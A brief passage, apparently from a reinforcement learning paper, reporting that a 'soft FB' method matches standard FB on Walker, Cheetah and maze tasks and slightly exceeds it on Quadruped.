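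Learning the extra policies did not worsen soft FB's performance on ordinary rewards. With little randomness, soft FB matched FB on the Walker, Cheetah and maze and slightly exceeded it on the Quadruped.
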